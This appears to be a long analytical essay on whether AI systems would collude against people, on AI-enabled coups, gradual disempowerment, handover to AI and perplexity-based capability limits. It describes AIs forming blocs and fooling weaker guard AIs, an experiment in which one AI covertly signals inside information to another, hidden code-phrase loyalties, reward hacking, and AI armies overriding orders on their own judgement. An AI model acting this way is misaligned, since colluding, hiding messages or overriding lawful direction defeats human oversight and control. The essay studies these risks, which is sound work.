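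An AI guard that is weaker than the AI it watches still has to be trustworthy. If it secretly shares that AI's aims, it would approve the actions people most need it to block. To catch the guard, people would need to recognise a conspiracy between AIs more capable than themselves, which is much the same problem they wanted the guard to solve.

### How a bloc could form

Copies of one model could form a bloc with hardly any bargaining, because they probably share goals and would often reach the same decision. Suppose a plot fails if any of 20 AIs reports it, and each has a 20% chance of doing so. The chance that none reports it is about 1% if they decide independently, but 80% if they are copies that all decide alike. So running more copies of a model may add very little protection. But Carlsmith notes that even copies could be rivals, because each might want power for itself, as clones of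 a ruthless egoist would.

AIs with different goals would have to make a deal to cooperate. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that superintelligences could do this by reasoning about one another's code to work out whether the others would keep their promises. He argues that people couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about such code. He expects that a group of 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

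The same ability would defeat auditing. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with the secret goal of making staples that designs tiny machines, and an AI with the secret goal of making paperclips that checks the designs. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approved its work. If the checker could verify this commitment, any reward people offered for raising the alarm would be small by comparison.

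*A Common-Sense Case* describes a way to make such a deal last. The AIs could jointly build a successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own, then hand over all their resources to it. None would have to trust the others afterwards. People couldn't join because they don't know how to specify their own values exactly or check whether an AI has them. The AIs would also have little reason to invite people, since every extra party would reduce the others' shares.

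The essay's main argument is simpler and doesn't require AIs to read code. It is that parties that negotiate often and quickly have more chances to defend their interests than a party that attends an occasional meeting. In the essay's example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other, but they meet many times between the tribe's audiences with them, and each can offer the other a better deal than the tribe can.

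McCluskey agrees that AIs will probably cooperate better with one another than with people, but he doubts that they could merge their goals so neatly. An AI's values might not fit into a formula, and its partners might suspect that the code it showed them was fake. He also expects AIs of roughly human ability to be bad at this, because evolution selected people heavily for understanding one another and developers would probably emphasize that skill less in AIs. This could give people time, and perhaps enough bargaining power to get some human values into the AIs' agreement, though McCluskey is unsure how much the time would help.

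Developers may no longer be neglecting that skill. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that negotiate on trading platforms and personal assistants that work together to schedule appointments.

Predicting that AIs will form a bloc requires more support than predicting that one AI will misbehave. Carlsmith says that anyone predicting a bloc has to explain why all the AIs involved are misaligned, how they coordinate, why the deal is worthwhile when each gets only a share of the gains, and why they would prefer it to a deal that leaves some people with real power. If the AIs rebel separately, the timing also needs explaining, because a long gap between rebellions would let people bring one under control before the next began.

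### Three AIs and humanity

An example with invented numbers shows when an AI would do better by joining a bloc than by defending people. People own 40 of the world's 100 units of wealth, and three equally strong AIs own 20 each. Two of the AIs have decided to attack people and invite the third to join them. The side that loses the war loses everything. If the third AI joins, the bloc has a 90% chance of winning, and its members will divide everything equally if they win. If it warns people and fights on their side, the two attackers have a 20% chance of winning.

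Joining the attack is worth 0.9 × 33.3, or 30, to the third AI. Informing without a reward is worth 0.8 × 20, or 16, so an AI that cares only about its own wealth joins. But the two attackers would forfeit 40 units if they lost, and people could promise the informer some of that. Any reward above 17.5 makes informing the better choice. If people won and paid slightly more than 17.5, they would still be richer than before the war.

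| Situation | Joining is worth | Informing is worth | The AI does better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 30 | 16 | Joining |
| People promise a reward of 20 | 30 | 32 | Informing |
| People promise 20, but the AI thinks there is only an even chance they will pay | 30 | 24 | Joining |
| No reward, but the bloc's members would later fight and destroy half of everything | 15 | 16 | Informing |
| No reward, but the AI values people's survival at 25 | 32.5 | 36 | Informing |

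The fourth row shows how distrust within the bloc could protect people, but only if a conflict among its members would be very destructive. If two of the AIs just robbed the third, they would gain what it lost, so an AI with a one-in-three chance of being the victim would expect the same wealth as if there were no robbery. A jointly built successor would remove even this protection, because the members would have nothing left to fight over.

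The last row supports the commenter's hope for partly aligned AIs. In this example, an AI would inform without any reward if it valued people's survival at more than 20, the value of everything it owned. Partial alignment has to be fairly strong to be enough by itself, but a weaker concern for people would still reduce the reward they needed to offer.

The attackers can also raise their offer. The third AI's decision changes their chance of winning from 20% to 90%, and people's chance from 10% to 80%. With 100 units at stake, that difference is worth 70 units to each side, so neither can simply outbid the other. At their limit, people would have to promise the AI 87.5 units and keep only 12.5.

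The outcome may therefore depend on whose promise the AI believes. Suppose each side offers it 60 units if that side wins, and an AI that gets cheated receives nothing. Counting only each side's chance of winning, the attackers' offer is worth 54 and people's is worth 48. If the AI is 90% sure that people would keep their promise but only 60% sure that the attackers would, people's offer is worth 43.2 and the attackers' 32.4, so it informs on the attackers. If it can verify the attackers' promise by reading their code, their offer is worth the full 54 and it joins them. This is why Yudkowsky's argument depends so heavily on AIs' ability to verify one another's commitments.

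People can't let AIs inspect their minds, but they can build a record of promptly rewarding AIs that report wrongdoing. They could also reward only the first AI to report a plot, so that every plotter would worry about another reporting first. Competition authorities use this method against cartels by letting the first member to confess escape a fine. Some rewards would require few resources. An AI with modest goals might want only secure computing power and protection from deletion, and it would gain little from a bidding war over the rest of the world.

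### What AI agents have done so far

There is much less evidence than argument about whether AIs would conspire. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in which an AI gave general investment advice. The researchers gave it negative inside information about Microsoft, which it wasn't supposed to disclose, and said it could talk about the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI made a remark about clouds on the horizon that was cryptic to human readers. A second AI worked out that the news was bad and gave advice that would have seemed odd to anyone without the inside information.

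The experiment suggests that AIs can pass information to one another without people understanding it. To form a bloc, they would also have to prefer conspiring to collecting a reward for exposing the conspiracy, and the experiment didn't offer them that choice. Asking an AI which it would choose wouldn't settle the question, because GPT-5.6's stated principles were a poor guide to its conduct in Ozer and Nti's tests.

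Testing AIs one at a time wouldn't settle it either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system when they interact. They add that even an overseer who could read every message might be unable to tell coordination from ordinary communication. If so, an overseer would learn more by testing how AIs respond to planted faults than by reading their messages. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues are anticipating threats, and they say the kinds they describe are not yet widely observed in practice.

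The way people deploy AIs also affects how easily the AIs could conspire. Another commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* pointed out that software services often handle one request and then forget it. An AI might check a hospital patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, a building's structure, with no memory of the first task and no idea who sent either. Such an AI would struggle to keep a bargain with another AI. The commenter didn't claim this was a complete defence.

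The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed similar precautions. Several different systems would suggest answers, a varied set of critics would examine them, and each system would receive only the information its task required. A single honest critic could then expose a deception. McCluskey thinks that the added burden is bearable but that a typical developer wouldn't choose to take it on without widespread concern about collusion. He estimates a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas would give people enough time to find a more stable solution with AI's help. The precautions are hardest to apply to agents that remember their past actions and manage long projects, and many companies want such agents.

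### A balance that leaves people out

Even if no bloc formed and no AI could dominate the rest, people might keep nothing. Rival AIs might restrain one another if they stayed close in strength, but whether people kept a share would still depend on whether any of those AIs gained by protecting them or cared enough about them to do it anyway.

The history of colonisation shows that rivalry between strong powers doesn't always protect weaker peoples. *A Common-Sense Case* treats colonial powers as enemies who cooperated against native peoples. The first commenter replied that they mostly competed, that native peoples allied with one or another of them, and that the choice of ally mattered. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. The commenter has the stronger argument about rivalry, but that rivalry didn't stop the colonial powers from taking most of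 the land. The Cherokee's advantage didn't last either. In the 1830s, when they had little prospect of help from any rival power, the United States forced most of them out of their homeland.

The three-AI example shows this in numbers. People had something to bargain with because an AI that sided with them had an 80% chance of defeating the other two. Suppose AIs become so capable that human help matters much less, and this chance drops to 25%. Even if people promised the third AI all 100 units, informing would be worth only 25 to it, compared with 30 for joining. The three AIs would still be equally strong, and none could rule the other two, but people would have lost their share because they could no longer affect who won.

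AIs in such a world might respect one another's property under a law that excluded humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, predicts that superintelligences acting on their own to gain power, whether one or several, would shape the future more or less exclusively. McCluskey compares humans to cats, which have trained people to feed them and pay for their medical care. People still cooperate to have cats sterilised, and cats cannot take part in that decision.

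AIs could also harm people without attacking them. McCluskey points out that all computers give off heat, and that a large enough population of AIs could warm the Earth until biological life struggled to function. A balance of power would give the AIs a reason to settle disputes over heat that damaged one another's machines, but not to keep the planet cool enough for people.

Rival AIs would also have little reason to intervene if people gave up power voluntarily. A commenter discussing *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* objected to claims about violent or unlawful AI takeovers, but conceded that the objection didn't cover a peaceful takeover, in which people hand control to AIs over time. In that case, each AI might gain authority on the same terms as its rivals, and none would lose by letting the handover continue.

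## The case that checks fail once AI does the work of soldiers, police and workers

People could also lose power by giving AI the jobs that let them restrain their rulers. A president who wants to close the legislature needs soldiers to surround the building, police to clear the streets and officials to keep the government running. Any of them can check the president by refusing.

Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), argues that political power has always rested on the cooperation of many people. He is a former White House adviser who now leads a team at OpenAI studying how a free society should adapt to AI. States have needed some people to use force on their behalf and others to pay for it out of their wages, so rulers had to bargain with the population. Ball warns that AI could replace the soldiers and bureaucrats, and that the output of data centres could supply the money.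 People might still vote but have little say. The title comes from James Madison, who doubted that written guarantees alone would restrain anyone hungry for power.

### How refusal defeats a coup

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, chancellor of Germany. The elected ministers fled, but a general strike stopped the trains and cut off much of the city's water and electricity. Senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and he gave up after four days.

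Kapp had enough soldiers to take the capital but too few people willing to run it. Capable AI could have replaced most of the people he lacked by keeping the power stations running, paying the troops and administering the ministries during the strike.

Illegal orders are also harder to carry out when they depend on people, who can refuse. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. An order like that passes through many people, any of whom can stall, warn the victims, fail to turn up or talk to a journalist afterwards. An AI that obeys anyone with the right authorisation does none of this.

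A ruler doesn't have to automate the whole army to escape this check. Suppose a coup needs 60 of 100 army units, and only 30% of human units would take part. With an all-human army, 30 units take part and the coup fails. If AI units always obey, replacing 43 human units is enough, because about 17 of the 57 units that are still human would also take part.

Strikes lose their force in a similar way. If wages make up 60 of every 100 units of output, a ruler can't end a general strike by tripling everyone's pay, because the extra 120 would exceed total output. Once machines do nearly all the work and wages fall to 0.6, tripling them costs only another 1.2. The few remaining workers might still be able to stop production, as Lee's example of the last 1% of a job suggests, but the ruler could afford to bribe them all or place them all under guard.

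### Whom the AI soldiers obey

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to take over a country. A head of government could openly insist that military AI systems obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve one person, so that it passes its tests, goes into use throughout the government and starts obeying that person when it receives a signal. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might resist them.

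The three dangers need different remedies: laws on who may command military AI for open personal loyalty, audits of the model and its training for hidden loyalty, and shared access to strong systems for the monopoly. Hidden loyalty is probably the hardest to remove, because an AI that helps build its successors could pass it on to them.

The summary of *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Davidson, gives an estimated 10% chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. That would be about one chance in 285 each year if the risk were constant, which is implausible because armies can't rely on AI soldiers yet. The 10% figure is a judgement, with no past cases to base it on.

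A country's own defenders can endanger it. The case for a US race to build superintelligence before China assumes that the winner could overpower any other state. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if so, the company, project leader or security agency in control could also overpower the rest of its own country, making a coup far more likely. A race would increase this risk because the work would go ahead quickly and in secret, with no chance for the public to object.

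Copies of the same AI also tend to decide alike, so an army of them would either obey or refuse as a whole. Suppose a coup needs the support of at least eight of ten units, and human units decide independently.

| Chance that any one unit obeys | Coup succeeds with ten human units | Coup succeeds with ten copies of one AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Less than 0.01% | 20% |
| 60% | 17% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% |

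The AI copies are far more dangerous than human soldiers in the first row, where most soldiers would refuse. The figures somewhat overstate how well human soldiers would resist, because real soldiers watch what others do and tend to join the side that seems to be winning. Still, a plotter has to win over many human soldiers but needs to succeed only once with the copies.

A coup leader who replaced human soldiers with AI might soon lose power to it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. If the AIs handed power straight back to the plotter, the commenter added, that would be evidence that somebody had aligned them. So human soldiers protect people from AI as well as from one another, and replacing them would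 remove both protections.

### The staff a dictator would still need

Hegemon's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes an old problem dictators have with subordinates. A general good enough to win wars is also good enough to stage a coup, so dictators promote loyal but mediocre people and put up with bad government. Dictators could use AI to escape this problem, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

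China monitored its officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials it monitored resisted, and local governments began dropping the system in 2019. Their resistance was a refusal to cooperate, though for a bad reason, and it worked because the state still needed them.

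Replacing workers with AI removes their chance to resist from inside their jobs. The head of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, has said that some of its news anchors are AI-generated and praised them for needing no salary. Such anchors also can't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked into a live Russian television broadcast with an anti-war sign. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years.

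Hegemon predicts that the project will disappoint its sponsors, because AI systems will need a small staff of engineers and data scientists for the foreseeable future. Such a staff might restrain a dictator better than its size suggests. If 100 engineers could each disable the system, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them did would be 63%. But 100 people are easy to watch. If surveillance reduced each engineer's chance of sabotage to 0.1%, the overall chance would fall to about 10%, and it would fall to zero if AI learned to maintain itself.

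### Losing power without a coup

People could lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. If AI does that work instead, states and companies no longer need people and have less reason to look after them. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or AI systems plotting together. Trouble in one part of society would also spread to others, for example when companies that no longer employ people spend their profits on lobbying against rules that protect the public.

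Consider a government that takes 30% of all income. People earn 80 in wages and AI systems earn 20. A proposed rule would give AI companies first claim on land and electricity, which would cut wages by 10% and raise AI income by 20%. The government would lose 2.4 in tax on wages and gain 1.2 in tax on AI, so its treasury would oppose the rule. If AI income were 180, the treasury would still lose 2.4 but gain 10.8, so it would support the rule. The treasury would come out ahead once AI income passed 40, at which point people would still earn two-thirds of all income. This shift weakens what Olson called an encompassing interest, even though the government is elected and means no harm.

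A government's sources of revenue don't fully determine how it treats its citizens. Pensioners produce little, but they vote in large numbers, and democratic governments treat them rather well. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, though its democracy was well established before it found oil. Voters who saw AI companies growing rich at their expense could elect someone to tax those companies and share out the proceeds.

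In both examples, however, the state still relies on human soldiers, police and officials. Even with its oil money, a Norwegian government that cancelled an election would need Norwegians to enforce the decision. If a state needed people for neither revenue nor force, votes would matter only as long as whoever commanded the AI systems chose to respect them. Hadshar, writing for 80,000 Hours, sees coups and slower economic shifts as related routes to the same concentration of power, so a population that had lost its economic power would be poorly placed to stop a later coup.

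Companies also face pressure to hand control to AI. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which Ball adapted from a lecture at Harvard, describes a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and decide where to invest. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it. When this happens across the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Ball opposes the "silent consensus" of his title, a mostly unspoken assumption he finds common in the technology industry that human control of world affairs will end.

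Suppose companies producing 5% of output remove their human managers and then grow by 15% a year, while the rest keep theirs and grow by 5%. Companies without human managers would produce about a quarter of all output after 20 years and two-thirds after 40, even if no other company removed its managers. The growth rates are invented, and human customers and judges might slow such companies down, but the example shows why most owners' reluctance to remove human managers wouldn't be enough to keep humans in charge of most production.

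A law requiring every company to keep people in charge would remove the advantage at home, but companies in countries without the law would still outgrow the others. According to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, Ball's remedies included clearer limits on the power of AI systems, agreements between government and industry, restricting information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The magazine objected that this would create a monopoly. If that account is fair, the objection is serious, because giving a few people exclusive access to the strongest AI would create one of the three situations that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

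### An army loyal to democracy

In an October 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that would-be tyrants in democracies fail because the workers and soldiers they need believe in democratic rule and refuse to help. He proposes giving AI soldiers the same belief. Any AI that replaces these people, he argues, has to share it and be loyal to democracy ahead of any person or group.

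Alexander reaches this conclusion by ruling out other arrangements. Giving everyone an equal share of the AI systems that do economic work wouldn't help, because the army has to take orders from someone. If it takes them from the president, the president can stage a coup whenever he likes. If the president, the speaker of the House and the joint chiefs of staff must all agree, they can share power among themselves. Orders could require 51% of voters to approve them personally with digital keys, but he doubts anyone would set this up.

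He grants that his solution is a form of handover, in which AI systems have final authority over government or security. The government would ultimately depend on AIs that believed in democracy. He thinks this isn't fundamentally different from relying on human soldiers, "just more final".

Human armies replace their soldiers every few years with young people from the general population, so an army's convictions tend to follow the country's. An AI army keeps the values its makers gave it until somebody retrains it. If one office can retrain it, that office controls the army and can remove its loyalty to democracy before giving an illegal order. If nobody can retrain it, any mistake in its values is permanent.

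An AI army that refuses illegal orders would be a check on human rulers, but only its own values would restrain it, because no human force could defeat it. The incentives that restrain a human ruler would then depend entirely on the AI's good character. A shop would have the same problem if a second clerk counted the first clerk's till every night and nobody was strong enough to sack the second clerk. The first clerk would still have a reason to behave, but the shop would depend on the second clerk's honesty.

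Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, makes the same comparison with soldiers. It points out that seizures of power have needed many people's help, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse that help even if Anthropic asks for it. Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold whoever is using the power to account, and whether that person is acting openly.

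Unlike Alexander's army, Claude is restricted by its constitution in what it may do after refusing. It may decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down or retrained. This lets people correct an AI whose judgement is bad, but it would also let a tyrant who captured the company retrain Claude, provided he could find engineers willing to do it. Even then, the refusal would delay him. Kapp's coup lasted four days, and a plotter who needed weeks to retrain an AI army would give everyone else those weeks to organise.

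### Telling a coup from a lawful order

Katzke and Futerman agree that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But an AI that can refuse orders from a tyrant can also refuse them from an elected government, and it has to decide which one is giving the orders.

Suppose one in 10,000 orders to deploy troops inside the country is part of a coup. An AI that recognises 99% of those orders, and mistakes 1% of lawful orders for a coup, would refuse about 100 lawful orders for every illegal one. To refuse only about one lawful order for every illegal one, it would have to misjudge no more than one lawful order in 10,000. Some of the lawful orders might be to respond to a flood or stop a massacre, and refusing those would lead to deaths.

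The damage from a mistaken refusal depends on what the AI does next. If it sends the question to a court and obeys the ruling, the mistake delays things by some hours, but if it acts on its own judgement, it could bring down the government it was meant to protect. Alexander calls his vision "Kemalist AI", an awkward name because the Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded, and its officers overthrew an elected government in 1960. The new regime hanged the deposed prime minister the next year.

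An AI army would also influence who governs if it refused to act. When Kapp's troops approached Berlin in 1920, most of the army's commanders refused to fight them, so the elected ministers had to flee. An AI army would be in the same position if two candidates each claimed to have won an election and ordered it to remove the other. If it obeyed neither, whichever candidate controlled the police would probably prevail.

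Someone has to write the principles the AI applies in such a case, and a 2026 dispute showed how contentious that can be. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic wouldn't sign a contract with the US Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use Anthropic's technology for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, objected to depending on a supplier "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The department labelled the company a supply chain threat, and Anthropic sued.

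That dispute was over a contract, not an AI refusing an order, but the same question would arise if the limits were part of the AI's values. Nobody elected Anthropic, and an elected government has a fair complaint if a company can decide what the government's army will do. But an army that does whatever the government says is what a coup leader would want to inherit. *Reason* opposes handing control of AI to the government and calls for developers to train ethical behaviour into the models, which leaves the developers to decide what counts as ethical.

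A legislature could set the army's principles in public, and courts could interpret them. That would answer much of the complaint about legitimacy, though a party with a large majority could rewrite those principles as easily as any other law. Requiring the consent of several institutions, or a delay that spans an election, would make such a rewrite harder, but it would also slow the repair of a defect discovered during a crisis.

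People would then have to check that the AI held the values in the published text. Ozer and Nti's tests showed that asking it isn't enough, and a hidden loyalty is even harder to find. If only one code phrase out of a billion possible phrases triggers the loyalty, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. Inspectors could instead look inside the model or examine its training records, but they would be looking for something a skilled insider had tried to hide.

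Using several independently built models would reduce the risk from a single hidden flaw. If three developers each supplied a third of the army, each model had a 20% chance of joining a coup, and the plotters needed all three, their chance of success would fall from 20% with one model to 0.8%. This restores some of the protection that a human army gets from having many soldiers who each decide whether to obey. It works less well if the developers train their models alike, or if one intelligence agency has access to all three companies.

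### The dispute over handover

Alexander's broader case for handover is that a state is a service provider. If robots collect rubbish better than people do, cities will eventually let them, and he sees no reason why lawmaking should be different if AI does it better. He distinguishes this from what he calls true successionism, the belief that AIs should take over even if that means killing people or overriding their interests, and he considers that belief very bad. He thinks people should put their own interests first and may find that trustworthy AIs in control serve those interests well.

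He then imagines an election between four human politicians and a perfectly aligned AI that is wiser and kinder than any of them, and asks whether the reader would really vote against the AI. He also proposes a system that keeps people closer to the decisions, in which each citizen trains an AI on their political views and sends it to negotiate and vote in a vast assembly. Citizens could override their AI on any issue, but they could rely on this only if the AIs that carried out the assembly's laws respected the overrides.

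The heads of the leading AI companies say they reject handing control to AI. In November 2026, after the news site Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he said, he would not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

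This directly answers Alexander's point about garbage collectors. Someone who receives excellent services from a government they can't remove has lost something, which Bales would call disenfranchisement. Alexander could reply that his voters would choose the AI freely. That reply works for the first election, and for later ones if people could still vote the AI out and make it leave.

Amodei also distinguishes governing from particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours leaving entirely to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites his earlier remarks. In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which fits that distinction if he meant individual tasks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be the leaders and would order people around.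 That is harder to reconcile with what he says now, though predicting this outcome doesn't mean he endorsed it.

The distinction is clear for a car but much less clear for a ministry. A government might automate drafting rules, assessing claims and choosing whom to inspect, and treat each as a task. An official who signs off on 5,000 such decisions in an eight-hour day has under six seconds for each. A person would still be governing on paper. Handover by drift would consist of many steps like this, none of which would look like a surrender of free will by itself.

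Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that losing all agency and control in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". In a blog post quoted in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reproduces their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If that is right, giving an AI army good values would make it more likely to treat people well but wouldn't keep them in charge of it.

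The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei means what he says, and reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also disowned the silent consensus. But he objects that none of them has a workable alternative. Apart from not building superintelligence, he says, every alternative he knows of either involves something worse than handover or would quickly fail. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want handover, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that wiser AIs will help them find a solution.

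The companies' own conduct gives his complaint some support. Amodei wrote that Anthropic didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models entirely by itself. Yet according to The Straits Times, the company also disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, making the same argument about companies as Ball. Roon wrote that opposing handover is easy in principle, but that the organisations that give more of themselves over to AI have been the ones to succeed.

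Mowshowitz's argument is weaker as a proof that handover is unavoidable. Nobody has described a stable alternative as of autumn 2026, but that is poor evidence that none exists, and people are better able to look for one while their soldiers, officials and engineers are still mostly human. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to require reports on how much of the relevant work companies have automated, so that governments would at least notice how far a handover had gone.

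The alternative that Mowshowitz takes most seriously comes from Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, and to keep trustworthy systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the latter never become strong enough to endanger the world. He says developers are not on course to do this. It would require a cap on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

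## The case for limiting how far any AI system gets ahead

Barak's missing cap is part of a wider position. If a balance of power requires rough equality, and AI improves much faster than people do, then the balance will last only if people deliberately maintain it. Supporters of limits want nobody to build a vastly stronger AI until people have some way to control it, so they don't have to decide whether law, trade or rivalry could restrain one.

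Power doesn't have to be exactly equal. In Goldstein's bargaining example, people have a reason to attack at once because the AIs' chance of winning a war will rise from 50% to 90%. If a limit stopped the rise at 60%, people could get as much as 50 of the 100 units by settling later, compared with 40 from fighting now. They might well prefer to wait. If the AIs' chance could rise above 70%, settling later would get people less than 40 units, and they would again have a reason to attack at once.

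A limit can apply to the gap between AI systems and people, or to the gap between the leading AI system and rival systems. Closing one gap doesn't close the other. Three evenly matched companies might all have systems that nobody could stop, and a single company might overpower everyone else with AI no cleverer than a human expert.

### A ceiling based on prediction

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the second would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the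 AI was doing.

The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it eight days earlier.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the three tokens that actually came next had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The model's perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means its uncertainty was on average the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 1.39, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

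Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began solving major open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The small gains per token compound, so over 100 tokens the latest of these models gives the actual text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

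Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. Loss has an advantage over tests of particular skills, which can't detect abilities nobody thought to test for and go out of date as models improve. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named no first limit or date, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he didn't say who would verify that companies had complied.

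The scale also has no useful mark for human ability. In 2022, Redwood Research found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, which could do hardly any human jobs. Perplexity can therefore be used to cap AI's ability, but not to measure how far AI is ahead of people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Someone would have to choose the cap by judgement, perhaps by using the score of the most capable model that people could still monitor reliably. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the choice of how much smarter than people AI should become "a very deep question" for society.

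### What a ceiling on loss would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that AI must not be left to improve itself without human oversight, but he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

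Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and can make it far more capable without lowering its loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
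|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, and his graph shows how large it is. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little in loss. A loss ceiling set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made between the two.

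Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. With flawed rewards, this training can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue aims its makers didn't intend. In Anthropic's automated tests, the average score for misaligned behaviour was lower for Fable 5.2 (2.67) than for Haiku 5.5 (3.19), a much smaller pretrained model. That suggests a ceiling on pretraining could make models less safe, though Kaplan cautions that models have become better at recognising tests.

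A target also gives developers a reason to manipulate the measurement. For example, a model's loss per token depends on how it divides text. If its total loss on a passage is 200, dividing the passage into 250 tokens gives an average of 0.8, while dividing it into 200 longer tokens gives 1.0. A developer close to the ceiling could therefore make its model look weaker by using longer tokens. Averaging over characters would prevent this, but companies would still need a common test text. OpenAI's published figures measure loss on its private code, which its rivals can't use.

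Even an honest measurement would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only 22% if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger increases in intelligence, so loss would become a less precise measure of intelligence just as errors in judging it become more dangerous.

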